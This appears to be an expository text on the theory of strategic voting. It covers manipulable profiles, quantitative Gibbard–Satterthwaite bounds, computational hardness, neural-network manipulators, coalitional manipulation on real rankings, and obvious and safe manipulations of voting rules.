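We can count the status-quo rule's manipulable profiles for any number of voters *n*, as long as there are at least three, and any number of alternatives *m*:

1. There are *n* choices for the voter who could gain by lying.
2. There are *m* − 1 choices for the alternative *x*, different from *a*, that everyone else names.
3. Each of the other *n* − 1 voters can order the remaining alternatives in (*m* − 1)! ways.
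4. The liar must prefer *x* to *a*, as she does in half of the *m*! rankings. But *x* is already first in (*m* − 1)! of these, which leaves *m*!/2 − (*m* − 1)! rankings, or (*m* − 2)(*m* − 1)!/2.

Multiplying these together gives *n*(*m* − 1)(*m* − 2)((*m* − 1)!)ⁿ / 2 manipulable profiles. Dividing by the total number of profiles, (*m*!)ⁿ, gives a share of *n*(*m* − 1)(*m* − 2)/(2*m*ⁿ). With three alternatives this is *n*/3ⁿ, which is 4.9% for four voters and 0.017% for ten.

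Maus, Peters and Storcken, in *Anonymous Voting and Minimal Manipulability*, establish the minimum number of manipulable profiles for anonymous, onto and tops-only rules when there are at least three alternatives and more voters than alternatives. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the example with three voters and three alternatives. With four voters and three alternatives, the minimum is 64 of the 1,296 profiles, while plurality has 240 manipulable profiles.

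The proof relies on counting rearrangements. If an anonymous rule is manipulable at one profile, it is also manipulable at every profile formed by exchanging the voters' rankings. When *n* − 1 voters name *b* and one names *c*, there are only *n* ways to arrange the first choices, the fewest possible unless all voters name the same alternative. The status-quo rule is manipulable only at profiles of this kind.

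If a rule is manipulable at a profile with four or more different first choices, then there are at least *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2) arrangements of first choices for which somebody can gain at half or more of the profiles. When *n* is greater than *m*, these manipulable profiles alone outnumber all those of the status-quo rule. Maus and colleagues use similar counts for profiles with two or three different first choices.

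Few electorates would want this rule, because it keeps *a* even if 99 of 100 voters name *b* and only one names *a*. Voters seldom gain by lying because they seldom affect the outcome. Bonifacio found this trade-off for every tops-only rule. Maus and colleagues mention that the Council of the European Union occasionally uses the rule, but they consider it too rigid for elections. They offer its share of manipulable profiles as a benchmark for other rules.

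Maus, Peters and Storcken found in related work that when anonymity is not required, the least manipulable unanimous, non-dictatorial rules are almost dictatorial, which makes them no more appealing than the least manipulable anonymous ones.

### How plurality's share falls as the electorate grows

Under plurality, a single voter can gain only if the winner leads by at most one vote and the voters have at least three different first choices. Under impartial culture with *n* voters, the gap between two alternatives is typically on the order of √*n*, so the chance that it is zero or one shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. With three alternatives, the share of manipulable profiles is roughly 1.5/√*n* for large electorates.

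| Voters | Plurality, three alternatives | Status-quo rule, three alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.7% | 11.1% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 4.9% |
| 100 | about 14% | less than one in 10⁴⁵ |
| 10,000 | about 1.5% | less than one in 10⁴⁷⁰⁰ |

With a hundred times as many voters, plurality's share thus falls only to about a tenth of what it was. *The Impact of a Coalition* (Xia, 2022) proves that many other common rules, including the Borda count and instant runoff, have the same 1/√*n* rate under impartial culture. If up to *B* voters can lie together, the chance of manipulation grows in proportion to *B*/√*n* until it levels off.

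This slow decline depends on the assumption that no alternative has an advantage. Suppose instead that each of 1,000 voters names *a* with probability 40%, and *b* and *c* with probability 30% each. On average, *a* leads by 100 votes. The chance that a single voter could gain by lying is about 0.004%, compared with about 4.6% under impartial culture. This chance falls exponentially as the number of voters grows.

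### Lower bounds for every rule

Under impartial culture, the status-quo rule makes manipulable profiles exponentially rare. Researchers have asked whether a more attractive rule could do the same, and have answered with quantitative versions of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which establish a minimum share of manipulable profiles rather than the existence of at least one.

The minimum has to depend on how close the rule is to a non-manipulable one. The distance *ε* is the smallest share of profiles at which the winner must change to make the rule non-manipulable. For example, the rule from an earlier section for two voters and three alternatives, which follows voter 1 except at one of the 36 profiles, has distance 1/36.

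Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, measure how often a random lie succeeds. They choose a profile at random, replace one voter's ballot with another random ranking and check whether she prefers the new winner. For three alternatives, they prove that the voters' chances of success add up to at least *Cε*⁶, or *C′ε*² if the rule is neutral. *C* and *C′* are positive constants, and *ε* is the rule's distance from dictatorships and from rules with at most two possible winners.

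Under plurality with three voters, three alternatives, alphabetical tie-breaking and uniformly random preferences, the voters' probabilities of gaining by submitting a random ranking sum to 2/27. A voter can gain only when all three first choices differ, which happens with probability 2/9. The two voters whose first choices lose the tie-break then each have a one-half chance of preferring the other losing alternative to the winner, and two of the six rankings they could submit would elect it.

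The proof by Friedgut and colleagues follows the earlier derivation from Arrow's theorem but allows for small errors. If random lies seldom succeed, the choice between *a* and *b* seldom depends on where voters rank *c*. The rule therefore yields pairwise comparisons that seldom form a cycle. A quantitative version of Arrow's theorem shows that these comparisons nearly always follow one voter, or nearly always put the same alternative at the top or the bottom.

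*The geometry of manipulation* gives the bound quoted earlier, *ε*²/(10⁴*n*³*m*³⁰), for neutral rules with four or more alternatives, where *ε* is the rule's distance from a dictatorship. The proof treats each profile as a point and joins two points if they differ in one voter's ranking. The rule divides the points into regions, one for each winner, and every manipulable profile lies on a border. The paper shows that three or more regions must meet in many places. The ordinary Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem then implies that there is a manipulable profile near each of these places.

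Neutrality is a serious restriction, because a rule that breaks ties alphabetically is not neutral. Nor is a rule that cannot elect one of the names on the ballot. In the New York State Senate elections of 2010, for instance, 828 people voted for a dead man. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, who report this case, remove the restriction. Their bound covers every rule for at least three alternatives:

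share of manipulable profiles ≥ *ε*¹⁵ / (10³⁹ *n*⁶⁷ *m*¹⁶⁶)

In this bound, *ε* is the distance from all the strategy-proof rules, including constant rules and those that share power over two possible winners.

### What such small bounds mean

For 100 voters, three alternatives and *ε* = 0.1, the bound by Mossel and Rácz guarantees that at least about one profile in 10²⁶⁷ can be manipulated. There are only about 10⁷⁸ profiles, so this amounts to less than one profile, while the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem already guarantees at least one. The bound starts to improve on the theorem at around 400 voters.

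Mossel and Rácz wanted to show that, for a fixed *ε*, the share of manipulable profiles cannot fall faster than a fixed power of the number of voters or alternatives. A share such as *n*/3ⁿ eventually falls below any such bound, so no rule can make manipulable profiles exponentially rare in large electorates while keeping a fixed distance from the non-manipulable rules. They did not try to make the numbers realistic.

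The status-quo rule does not contradict this. It is hard to manipulate because it is almost constant, and its distance from the rule that always elects *a* also shrinks exponentially. The two rules differ only when all voters name the same other alternative, which happens in 2/3ⁿ of the profiles when there are three alternatives.

The true share of manipulable profiles may be much larger than a tiny lower bound, so such a bound does not show that manipulation is rare. For common rules such as instant runoff, Xia closes the gap between 1/*n*⁶⁷ and 1/√*n* by showing that the exact rate is 1/√*n*. But all these bounds assume impartial culture, so they do not show that manipulation is common in practice. A different distribution of preferences can make manipulable profiles as rare as we like.

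### Can a rule make manipulation too hard to compute?

A voter who could gain by lying still has to find a lie that works. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, suggested that this search might be hard enough to protect elections. They studied a rule that counts head-to-head wins and breaks ties by the strength of the opponents each alternative beat. The winner is easy to compute, but deciding how to manipulate the rule is NP-complete, even for a voter who knows every other ballot. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

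Many familiar rules lack this protection. To elect *x* under the Borda count, a voter can put *x* first and then rank the others from the fewest points to the most, counting the other voters' ballots, so that the strongest rival gets no points from her. If this ballot does not elect *x*, no other will. She only has to try this for each alternative she prefers to the current winner.

Manipulations are even easier to find under tops-only rules, because a voter has only *m* possible reports. With 50 alternatives, she can try the 49 false ones and see which winner she likes best, whereas a rule that uses full rankings gives her about 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible ballots. Finding a manipulation of a tops-only rule could be hard only if working out the winner were hard, which would be a problem for honest elections too. Computational difficulty also can't stop a single voter when there are few alternatives,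 since three alternatives allow only six rankings.

Instant runoff seemed more promising. Bartholdi and Orlin (1991), in *Single transferable vote resists strategic voting*, proved that it is NP-hard for a single voter to manipulate when the number of alternatives is unlimited. "NP-hard" means at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. The difficulty comes from the elimination rounds, as a small example suggests:

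| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | *a-b-c* |
| 2 | *b-c-a* |
| 1 | *b-a-c* |
| 4 | *c-b-a* |

If everyone votes honestly, *b* drops out first with three votes, and *c* then beats *a* by 6 to 5. If one of the four voters who rank *a-b-c* puts *b* first instead, *b* and *c* have four votes each and *a* drops out with three. Then *b* beats *c* by 7 to 4, so this voter gets her second choice rather than her last.

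With dozens of alternatives, saving one in an early round changes which votes transfer in later rounds, but the voter does not have to try every ranking. At each round, a computer can work out which alternative would drop out without her vote, then consider both letting it go and saving it by putting it at the top of her ballot. If she saves it, her vote stays there until that alternative drops out, so she has no further choice to make until then. An existing method of this kind takes a number of steps that grows at most in proportion to *n* × 1.62ᵐ, where *n* is the number of voters and *m* the number of alternatives.

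### Worst cases and typical cases

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so a problem can be NP-hard even if nearly all the cases that arise are easy, just as a rule can be manipulable because of a single profile. Walsh (2010) studied typical cases in *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* by improving the search for manipulations of instant runoff and running it on millions of elections.

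Walsh used a computer program to test whether one voter could make a randomly chosen alternative win, in elections with up to 128 alternatives and 128 other voters. With 128 alternatives, the program could need more than 10²⁶ steps in the worst case. But when each voter was equally likely to have any ranking, the program took about three minutes on average for the largest elections, on an ordinary computer of the time. In almost every election, it quickly found a successful ballot or proved that none existed.

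Walsh found similar results when he made voters' rankings resemble each other, and when he sampled elections from two sets of real rankings, one by ten teams of scientists choosing a trajectory for a NASA spacecraft and the other by a university hiring committee. The searches became long only in elections with many voters and many alternatives, where a single voter had little chance of changing the result.

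An earlier study by Walsh did find hard cases under the veto rule, which elects the alternative with the fewest last-place votes. They arose when a group of voters with unequal weights tried to manipulate a nearly tied election in which the other votes were highly correlated. Adding even one voter whose preferences were unrelated to the others' made the problem easy.

The quantitative theorems give another reason not to rely on computational hardness. For neutral rules with at least four alternatives, *The geometry of manipulation* shows that if a random voter randomly shuffles four neighbouring alternatives in her ranking, the chance that this helps her is at least *ε*²/(10⁹*n*⁴*m*³⁴). This bound shrinks only polynomially as *n* and *m* grow, so manipulations cannot all be computationally hard to find.

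In practice, however, this guarantee is weak. With 100 voters, four alternatives and *ε* = 0.1, the bound is less than one in 10³⁹, so random guessing might take longer than the age of the universe. Friedgut and colleagues add that the result assumes uniformly distributed votes, and that perhaps only a few voters can find a useful lie. Walsh's experiments are therefore stronger evidence that hardness gives little protection, at least in elections of the sizes tested.

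### What a neural network can learn

Walsh's program had access to every other ballot. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) studied manipulators with less information in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*. They trained more than 100,000 neural networks, in 26 sizes, to manipulate eight voting rules in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 alternatives.

Each network received one voter's utilities (numbers that measure how much she likes each alternative) and one kind of information about the electorate, such as the number of first places for each alternative or the winner if everyone votes honestly. The network then chose a ranking for her to submit, while everyone else voted honestly. Holliday and colleagues measured her average gain over voting honestly, as a fraction of the utility difference between her favorite and least favorite alternatives. They compared it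 with the gain of an ideal manipulator who knew every other voter's ballot and always submitted the best possible ranking.

They used three models of preferences:

- In the uniform model, each voter's utility for each alternative is an independent random number between 0 and 1, which makes all rankings equally likely.
- In the Mallows model, voters' rankings cluster around a central ranking.
- In the spatial model, voters and alternatives are random points on a plane, and voters prefer alternatives closer to them.

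The networks gained most under the uniform model and least under the spatial one. Under the uniform and Mallows models, large enough networks learned to manipulate all eight rules profitably when they knew only which alternative would win each head-to-head majority vote. The Borda count was especially vulnerable, and even small networks could learn to exploit it. Black's rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses the Borda count, so it shared some of this vulnerability.

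The networks had little success manipulating instant runoff, although the ideal manipulator gained more under it than under some other rules. Instant runoff is therefore protected partly because it is hard to know which lie to tell. The next section covers what a voter must know to lie safely.

Minimax and Split Cycle were the two rules most resistant to manipulation across the three models. Minimax elects the alternative whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. Split Cycle ignores the narrowest defeat in each majority cycle and elects an alternative with no remaining defeats. Under the spatial model, even the best networks could not learn to manipulate either rule profitably.

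The networks also failed to learn to manipulate Nanson's rule under that model. This rule repeatedly removes every alternative with a below-average Borda score. The networks did learn to manipulate it under the other two models, even though doing so is NP-hard when the number of alternatives is unlimited. The elections had at most six alternatives, and therefore at most 720 possible ballots, so this result does not test whether NP-hardness protects elections with more alternatives.

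The numbers of voters and alternatives also mattered. Stable Voting, a refinement of Split Cycle, was barely manipulable with 11 voters but noticeably more so with 10, because an even number of voters allows head-to-head ties. As the number of alternatives rose from three to six, the ideal manipulator gained more, but the networks achieved a smaller fraction of that gain.

### Rates on real rankings

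Recent studies of real rankings usually test whether any group of voters could gain by lying together. The group may be of any size, but every member must prefer the new winner, and everyone else votes honestly. Such a group can manipulate a vote much more easily than a single voter can.

Under impartial culture with three alternatives, for instance, the plurality winner in a large electorate gets about a third of the first-choice votes. About half the voters prefer any given rival to the winner, and they can elect that rival if they all vote for it. As the electorate grows, the chance that some group can manipulate plurality therefore approaches 100%, while the chance that a single voter can do so approaches zero.

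De Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau (2026), in *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV*, note that the group's chance also approaches 100% for the Borda count and Minimax. They prove the same for a runoff between the two alternatives with the most first places, if there are at least four alternatives. For instant runoff, the limit is below 100%. They interpret such rates as a measure of regret, the chance that some voters will wish afterwards that they had voted differently, because large groups can rarely coordinate like this.

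Real rankings give much lower rates. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) tests the standard rules on 11,215 profiles based on Netflix users' film ratings and 10,044 based on political election ballots gathered by the organisation FairVote, all with 3 to 11 alternatives. On the Netflix data, groups could manipulate instant runoff in fewer than 12% of profiles for every number of alternatives. Durand's earlier *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (2025) found that no group could manipulate instant runoff in 95.87% of all the Netflix profiles and 96.30% of the FairVote ones.

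Most of this resistance comes from what Durand calls a super Condorcet winner, an alternative that has more than an average share of first places whichever rivals remain. That means more than half against any one rival, more than a third against any two, and so on. Suppose *c* is a super Condorcet winner and a group tries to elect *d* under instant runoff. To win, *d* must survive every round. Anyone who ranks *c* first among the remaining alternatives therefore prefers *c* to *d* and will not join the group. So *c* keeps its above-average share in every round and is never eliminated, and the group cannot elect *d*. A super Condorcet winner exists in 94.05% of the Netflix profiles and 96.20% of the FairVote ones.

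Durand explains the differences between rules with a model only slightly more realistic than impartial culture. Each voter has one particular ranking with probability *θ*, and otherwise a random one. As the electorate grows, the chance that some group can manipulate a rule approaches 100% if *θ* is below a threshold, and zero if it is above.

Under plurality, if *a* is first in the favoured ranking, it gets a share *θ* + (1 − *θ*)/*m* of the first places. Half of the voters with random rankings, a share (1 − *θ*)/2, prefer *b* to *a*. If they all name *b*, then *b* beats *a* when (1 − *θ*)/2 is larger than *a*'s share, that is, when *θ* is below the threshold (*m* − 2)/(3*m* − 2).

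| Rule | Threshold for *m* alternatives | Five alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 0 | 0% |
| Plurality with a runoff between the top two | (*m* − 3)/(5*m* − 3) | 9% |
| Minimax | 1/7 | 14% |
| Nanson's rule | (*m* − 2)/(4*m* − 5) | 20% |
| Plurality | (*m* − 2)/(3*m* − 2) | 23% |
| Black's rule | 1/4 | 25% |
| Borda count | (*m* − 2)/(*m* + 1) | 50% |
| Veto rule | 1 | 100% |

With a lower threshold, a smaller advantage for one ranking is enough to protect the rule. With five alternatives, the thresholds put most rules in nearly the same order as their actual rates in both data sets. They also correctly predict that plurality does about as well as Minimax and Nanson's rule with three alternatives but falls behind both as alternatives are added. The model is less accurate for rules that depend on last places. For example, it predicts too low a rate for Coombs's rule, which repeatedly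 removes the alternative with the most last places.

Instant runoff has the lowest manipulation rates on real rankings, whereas Minimax and Split Cycle best resisted manipulation by neural networks. The two results are compatible because a large group can overturn a clear victory, while a single voter can change only a close one. A committee worried about one shrewd member and a country worried about organised blocs could therefore reasonably choose different rules.

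The real data have limits too. The FairVote profiles are variations on only 162 elections, and many voters ranked only some of the alternatives, so Durand filled in the rest at random. Film ratings may also follow different patterns from political preferences. The calculations also treat every recorded ballot as honest. If some voters in the FairVote elections had already voted strategically, the true rates could be higher or lower than the estimates.

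## What must a voter know before a lie is safe or obviously worth telling?

A false ballot counts as a manipulation if, for at least one set of other ballots, it gives the voter a result she prefers to the one she would get by voting honestly. A voter who does not know the other ballots may miss the opportunity, or may lie and end up worse off. Researchers have asked how much she must know before a lie becomes attractive, and the answer differs even among rules that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows to be manipulable.

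### Comparing best and worst outcomes

Troyan and Morrill (2020), in *Obvious manipulations*, define manipulations that even a person with very little information could spot. In a vote, this person knows only which alternatives could win after each ballot she might cast. A manipulation is obvious if, by her true ranking, its worst possible outcome is better than the worst possible outcome of an honest vote, or its best is better than the best of an honest vote. A rule is not obviously manipulable (NOM) if none of its manipulations is obvious.

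Suppose three voters choose among the alternatives 1 to 5 by a median voter scheme, which adds two fixed ballots and elects the median of all five ballots. The table shows which alternatives can still win after one voter has reported hers. These alternatives again form an option set, but now her report is fixed and the others' vary.

| She names | Fixed ballots 3 and 3 | Fixed ballots 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
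| 1 | 1, 2 or 3 | any |
| 2 | 2 or 3 | any |
| 3 | 3 | any |
| 4 | 3 or 4 | any |
| 5 | 3, 4 or 5 | any |

Suppose her true ranking is 1-3-4-5-2 and both fixed ballots name 3. If she votes honestly for 1 and the other two voters name 2, her last choice, 2, could win. Naming 3 guarantees her second choice, so the lie is obviously worth telling, although it gives up the chance of electing 1.

Fixed ballots at 1 and 5 cancel out and leave the ordinary median of the three votes. The other two voters can elect anything they agree on, so a voter's best and worst possible outcomes are the same whatever she reports, and no manipulation is obvious. The rule is still manipulable. If the others name 2 and 5, her honest vote elects 2, while naming 3 elects 3, which she prefers. But she must know something about the other ballots to see this.

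### Why vetoes decide the matter

A voter vetoes an alternative if her report makes it impossible for that alternative to win. In the example with both fixed ballots at 3, she vetoes 2 by naming 3 but not by naming 1. Arribillaga and Bonifacio prove that an onto, tops-only rule is not obviously manipulable (NOM) exactly when every voter who can veto an alternative vetoes it with every report that does not name it.

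Suppose first that the condition fails. Then some voter can veto *x* by naming *r*, but *x* can still win when she names *p*, where *p* is not *x*. Let her true ranking have *p* first and *x* last. If she votes honestly, the worst possible outcome is *x*, and naming *r* rules it out. The lie is also profitable, since it replaces *x* with something better whenever an honest vote would have elected *x*, so it is an obvious manipulation.

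Now suppose the condition holds, and let *F* be the set of alternatives she can never veto. Whatever she names, the possible winners are that alternative and the members of *F*. (If she can veto the alternative she names, every other report vetoes it, so it must be able to win when she names it, because the rule is onto.) An honest vote therefore makes her favourite a possible winner, so no lie has a better best outcome. No lie has a better worst outcome either, because every member of *F* can still win. If *F* is empty, she always gets what she names and has no reason to lie.

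The status-quo rule passes this test even though voters have a lot of veto power. Each voter vetoes every alternative except the status quo and the one she names, but she does so consistently.

If an efficient tops-only rule is NOM, either only one voter can veto anything or all the vetoes concern the same alternative. Otherwise, some voter *i* could veto *x* and another voter *j* could veto a different alternative *y*. If *i* ranks *y* first and *x* second, and everyone else ranks *x* first and *y* second, efficiency requires *x* or *y* to win. But neither can win, because *i* has vetoed *x* and *j* has vetoed *y*.

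### Testing median schemes and quotas

Under a median voter scheme, a voter can veto everything below the lowest fixed ballot by naming that ballot's position. If the lowest fixed ballot is at the second-lowest alternative, she can veto only alternative 1, and she does so whenever she names anything else. If it is any higher, she can also veto alternative 2, but not by naming 1. The same reasoning applies at the top of the line. Arribillaga and Bonifacio's test therefore requires the lowest fixed ballot to be at one of the two lowest alternatives and the highest to be at one of the two highest. With five alternatives and two fixed ballots, 4 of the 15 possible pairs pass. If voters can choose any amount in an interval, there is no second-lowest or second-highest alternative, so the fixed ballots must include both ends.

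When some voters have more power than others, we can apply the test to each voter separately. A rule without a dictator passes only if no voter can veto any alternative except the two at the ends. The committee whose chair alone could secure spending of up to 50 fails, because a chair who likes 0 best and 20 least can rule out 20 by naming 50.

For voting by quota, Arribillaga and Bonifacio find that a rule is NOM exactly when every quota is between 2 and *n* − 1, so that no voter can add or block an object alone. Suppose three residents vote on a stadium, which needs two votes, and a car park, which needs one. One resident most wants the stadium alone and ranks building neither last. If she votes honestly, the town may build neither. She can rule out that outcome by also voting for the car park, which will then certainly be built. With three voters, the only NOM quota rule is majority voting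 on every object.

This result reverses a common ranking of quota rules. By several other standards, quotas of 1 and *n* are the hardest to manipulate, because they leave each voter fewer outcomes to influence.

### Rules that use whole rankings

A rule without vetoes is not obviously manipulable (NOM), whether or not it considers only first choices, because every outcome remains possible whatever a voter reports. Aziz and Lam (2021), in *Obvious Manipulability of Voting Rules*, apply this to rules that elect any alternative ranked first by all voters but one. With at least three voters, no voter can veto an alternative under these rules. Instant runoff, plurality and every rule that elects the Condorcet winner when there is one are therefore NOM. The Borda count is also NOM, but needs a separate proof when there are few voters and many alternatives.

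Aziz and Lam also study *k*-approval, under which each voter approves of *k* alternatives and the one with the most approvals wins. With ties broken in a fixed order, this rule is obviously manipulable exactly when *n* ≤ (*m* − 2)/(*m* − *k*).

For example, suppose three judges each reject one of five candidates. The candidate with the fewest rejections wins, and ties go to the first in alphabetical order. One judge ranks the candidates *b-c-d-a-e*. If she honestly rejects *e*, then *a* wins unless another judge rejects it. If she rejects *a* instead, *e* still cannot win, because the other two judges cannot reject all of *b*, *c* and *d*. The lie therefore improves her worst possible outcome from *a* to *d*.

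Aziz and Lam generated a million random rankings to measure how often a voter has an obvious manipulation. With three voters and 21 alternatives, 61% of rankings allow one if each voter rejects a single alternative, and 83% do if each rejects four. If each rejects seven, none do, because the voters together can then reject every alternative.

Passing the NOM test is weak evidence that a rule resists manipulation in practice. Plurality passes, although people often consider it one of the easiest rules to manipulate. A plurality voter can see from a poll that her favourite has little chance, but the definition of NOM does not account for polls or for how likely each outcome is.

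### Lies that cannot backfire

In *It's Not All Black and White*, Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025) consider a voter who knows the ballots of *k* other voters and thinks any combination of the remaining ballots is possible. A lie is a safe manipulation if no combination of those remaining ballots makes it worse for her than honesty and at least one makes it better. A rule's RAT-degree (short for "risk-avoiding truthfulness") is the smallest *k* for which some voter could have a safe manipulation, or *n*, the number of voters, if there is no such *k*.

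A strategy-proof rule has RAT-degree *n*, and a rule that voters can safely manipulate without knowing anything has RAT-degree 0. If a voter who knows *k* reports can sometimes manipulate a rule safely, so can a voter who knows *k* + 1. Take a case in which the safe lie helps, and reveal one more report from that case. The lie is still safe and can still help.

In the earlier plurality election with nine voters, one voter ranks *c-b-a* and ties go to *a*. If she knows only that four others name *a*, naming *b* is still risky. The remaining four might all name *c*, in which case *c* would win with her vote but lose the tie to *a* without it.

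Now suppose she also knows that a fifth voter names *b*. At most four voters, including her, can name *c*, so *c* cannot beat *a*. Naming *b* is now safe, because it can change the winner only from *a* to *b*, which happens if the other three voters name *b*.

The RAT-degree describes the most favourable case for the manipulator. In this election it is 5, but not every set of five known ballots would make a lie safe.

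### No more than half the voters

Yoshimura (2026), in *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules*, proves that a tops-only rule for at least three alternatives has a RAT-degree of at most ⌈*n*/2⌉, half the number of voters rounded up, if it is anonymous, unanimous and winner-monotonic. Winner monotonicity means that if *x* wins and a voter switches to naming *x*, then *x* still wins. Yoshimura allows voters to be indifferent between alternatives below their favourite.

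The proof resembles the one for strategy-proof tops-only rules. Suppose there are five voters and none of them ever has a safe manipulation when she knows three of the others' reports.

1. Any three reports must either settle the winner or leave every alternative possible. Suppose they instead left at least two possible winners but excluded *p*. If the remaining two voters both name *p* and then change their reports one at a time, some change must alter the winner, say to *y*. Let the voter who makes this change rank *p* first, *y* second and all the others equal last. Naming *y* is safe for her, because *p* cannot win and *y* still wins wherever it would have won before. It also helps her in this case, so she has a safe manipulation.

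2. At most one alternative can fail to win with three votes. If three votes for *a* do not settle the winner, every alternative is still possible, so *b* wins when the other two voters name it. By winner monotonicity, *b* also wins by three votes to two. If three votes for *b* did not settle the winner either, the same argument would show that *a* wins with two votes against three for *b*, which is a contradiction.

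3. Two alternatives, *a* and *b*, therefore always win with three votes. Consider the ballots *a*, *a*, *b*, *c*, *c*. Given the first three, the other two voters could elect *a* or *b*, so every alternative is possible and *c* wins when both name *c*. Now fix *b*, *c*, *c* instead. The other two voters can elect *b* by naming *b*, and we have just seen that they elect *c* by naming *a*. So every alternative is possible, and *a* must win when both name *a*. The same five ballots would have to elect both *c* and *a*.

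The same argument works for any larger odd number of voters. With an even number, the last step is shorter because an equal split between *a* and *b* would have to elect both.

Each condition is necessary. A dictatorship, which is not anonymous, and a constant rule, which is not unanimous, both have RAT-degree *n*. Yoshimura shows that winner monotonicity is also needed, using a rule for three alternatives numbered 0, 1 and 2. If the vote is not unanimous, the rule adds up the voters' numbers and elects the remainder after division by 3. If a voter does not know one of the other ballots, that ballot may bring the other voters' total to a multiple of 3, in which case the alternative she names wins. Any lie could therefore make her favourite lose. With four or more voters, this rule has RAT-degree *n* − 1, but hardly anyone would adopt it, since an extra vote for the winner can make it lose.

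Hartman and colleagues describe a similar rule that uses all the ballots to select a dictator. Under this rule, a voter may do better by staying at home, because her ballot can make someone else the dictator. Hartman and colleagues leave open whether a non-dictatorial rule without this defect can have a RAT-degree above ⌈*n*/2⌉ + 1.

### Why majority rules reach the limit

A tops-only rule reaches Yoshimura's limit if it is anonymous and winner-monotonic and always elects an alternative named by more than half the voters. Suppose a voter whose favourite is *p* considers naming *s*, and she knows fewer than ⌈*n*/2⌉ other reports. She and the unknown voters then form a majority, so *p* wins if they all name *p*, and *s* wins if they all name *s*. If they switch from *p* to *s* one at a time, some switch is the first to make *p* lose. For all she knows, that switch is hers, so the lie could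 make her favourite lose.

Plurality meets these conditions when a fixed order breaks ties. Hartman and colleagues treat a tie as a separate outcome and obtain nearly the same result, *n*/2 + 1 for an even number of voters. They also show that the veto rule, which elects the alternative that the fewest voters rank last, has a RAT-degree of only about *n*/*m*. With 100 voters and five alternatives, veto's RAT-degree is between 19 and 21, compared with 51 for plurality.

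The veto rule does worse because a voter can learn from a few ballots that an alternative has no chance. If more than a fifth of the voters put *e* last, some other alternative must have fewer last places. A voter who likes *e* least can then safely put her second-worst alternative last instead.

### Fixed ballots and quotas

Yoshimura proves that a median voter scheme has a RAT-degree of 1 + min(*ℓ*, *r*), where *ℓ* and *r* are the numbers of fixed ballots at the lowest and highest alternatives. In the earlier example, a council of five chooses how many thousand pounds to spend on a playground. Suppose each member may name any whole number from 0 to 100.

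| Fixed ballots | NOM? | RAT-degree |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 100, 100 | Yes | 3 |
| 0, 0, 0, 100 | Yes | 2 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | No | 1 |
| 30, 30, 30, 30 | No | 1 |
| 20, 40, 60, 80 | No | 1 |

To see where the formula comes from, suppose a member likes 0 best and otherwise prefers more spending to less, so that 1 is her last choice. For 0 to win, at least five of the nine ballots must be at 0. The ordinary median places two fixed ballots there. If she knows that three other members have not named 0, at most four ballots can be at 0: the two fixed ones, her own and the remaining member's. Since 0 cannot win, she can safely name 100, which can only raise spending. If she knew only two other reports, the remaining members might vote so that 0 wins if she is honest but loses if she lies.

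For an odd number of voters, the ordinary median is the only median voter scheme that reaches a RAT-degree of ⌈*n*/2⌉. Every median scheme with a RAT-degree of at least 2 has a fixed ballot at each end, which makes it not obviously manipulable (NOM).

Under a quota rule with *n* voters, *q* votes are enough to include an object with quota *q*, and *n* − *q* + 1 refusals are enough to exclude it. The fewest reports that can settle whether the group chooses the object is therefore min(*q*, *n* − *q* + 1), and the rule's RAT-degree is the smallest of these values among its objects. With nine voters, a quota of five gives 5 and a quota of six gives 4. Suppose a resident's first choice is to build neither a stadium nor a car park, and her second choice is to build both. If she knows that enough others have voted for the car park to get it built, she cannot get her first choice, so she can safely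 vote for the stadium. A quota rule is NOM exactly when its RAT-degree is at least 2.

### How the measures disagree

The status-quo rule is NOM, and it has the fewest manipulable profiles of any anonymous, onto and tops-only rule when there are more voters than alternatives. Yet its RAT-degree is 1 however many people vote, because lies under this rule seldom hurt the voter who tells them. Suppose the status quo is *a* and a voter ranks *c-b-a*. If she knows that one other person has named *b*, she knows that *c* cannot win. Naming *b* then either elects *b* or leaves *a* in place, so the lie is safe.

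The reverse can also happen. Yoshimura gives a rule for three voters that elects *b* if anyone names it. Otherwise, it elects *a* if at least two voters name *a*, and *c* if not. Its RAT-degree is 2, the highest its class allows, but it is obviously manipulable. A voter who ranks *a-b-c* might get *c* by voting honestly, but naming *b* guarantees *b*. The lie is not safe, because it gives up *a* when both other voters name *a*.

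Arribillaga and Massó (2016), in *Comparing generalized median voter schemes according to their manipulability*, compare voting rules without considering what a voter knows about the other ballots. For each rule, they take the set of preference rankings with which a voter could gain by lying under at least one combination of the others' ballots. One rule is at least as manipulable as another if its set includes the other's. They compare individual rankings rather than profiles, which list every voter's ranking, because a voter knows her own preferences but may not know anyone else's.

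The relative manipulability of two onto median voter schemes depends only on their lowest and highest fixed ballots. A scheme is at least as manipulable as another if the range between its lowest and highest fixed ballots contains the other's range. A wider range leaves more outcomes possible after an honest vote, and a voter is sure to have no reason to lie only if her preferences are single-peaked over those outcomes. The ordinary median of three or more votes has fixed ballots at both ends, so it is among the most manipulable of these schemes.

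We can count these rankings for three voters and the alternatives 1 to 5, which allow 120 rankings:

| Rule | Rankings that can ever gain from a lie | NOM? | RAT-degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status-quo rule that keeps 3 | 72 | Yes | 1 |
| Median with fixed ballots 3 and 3 | 76 | No | 1 |
| Plurality, with ties to the lowest number | 90 | Yes | 2 |
| Ordinary median | 104 | Yes | 2 |

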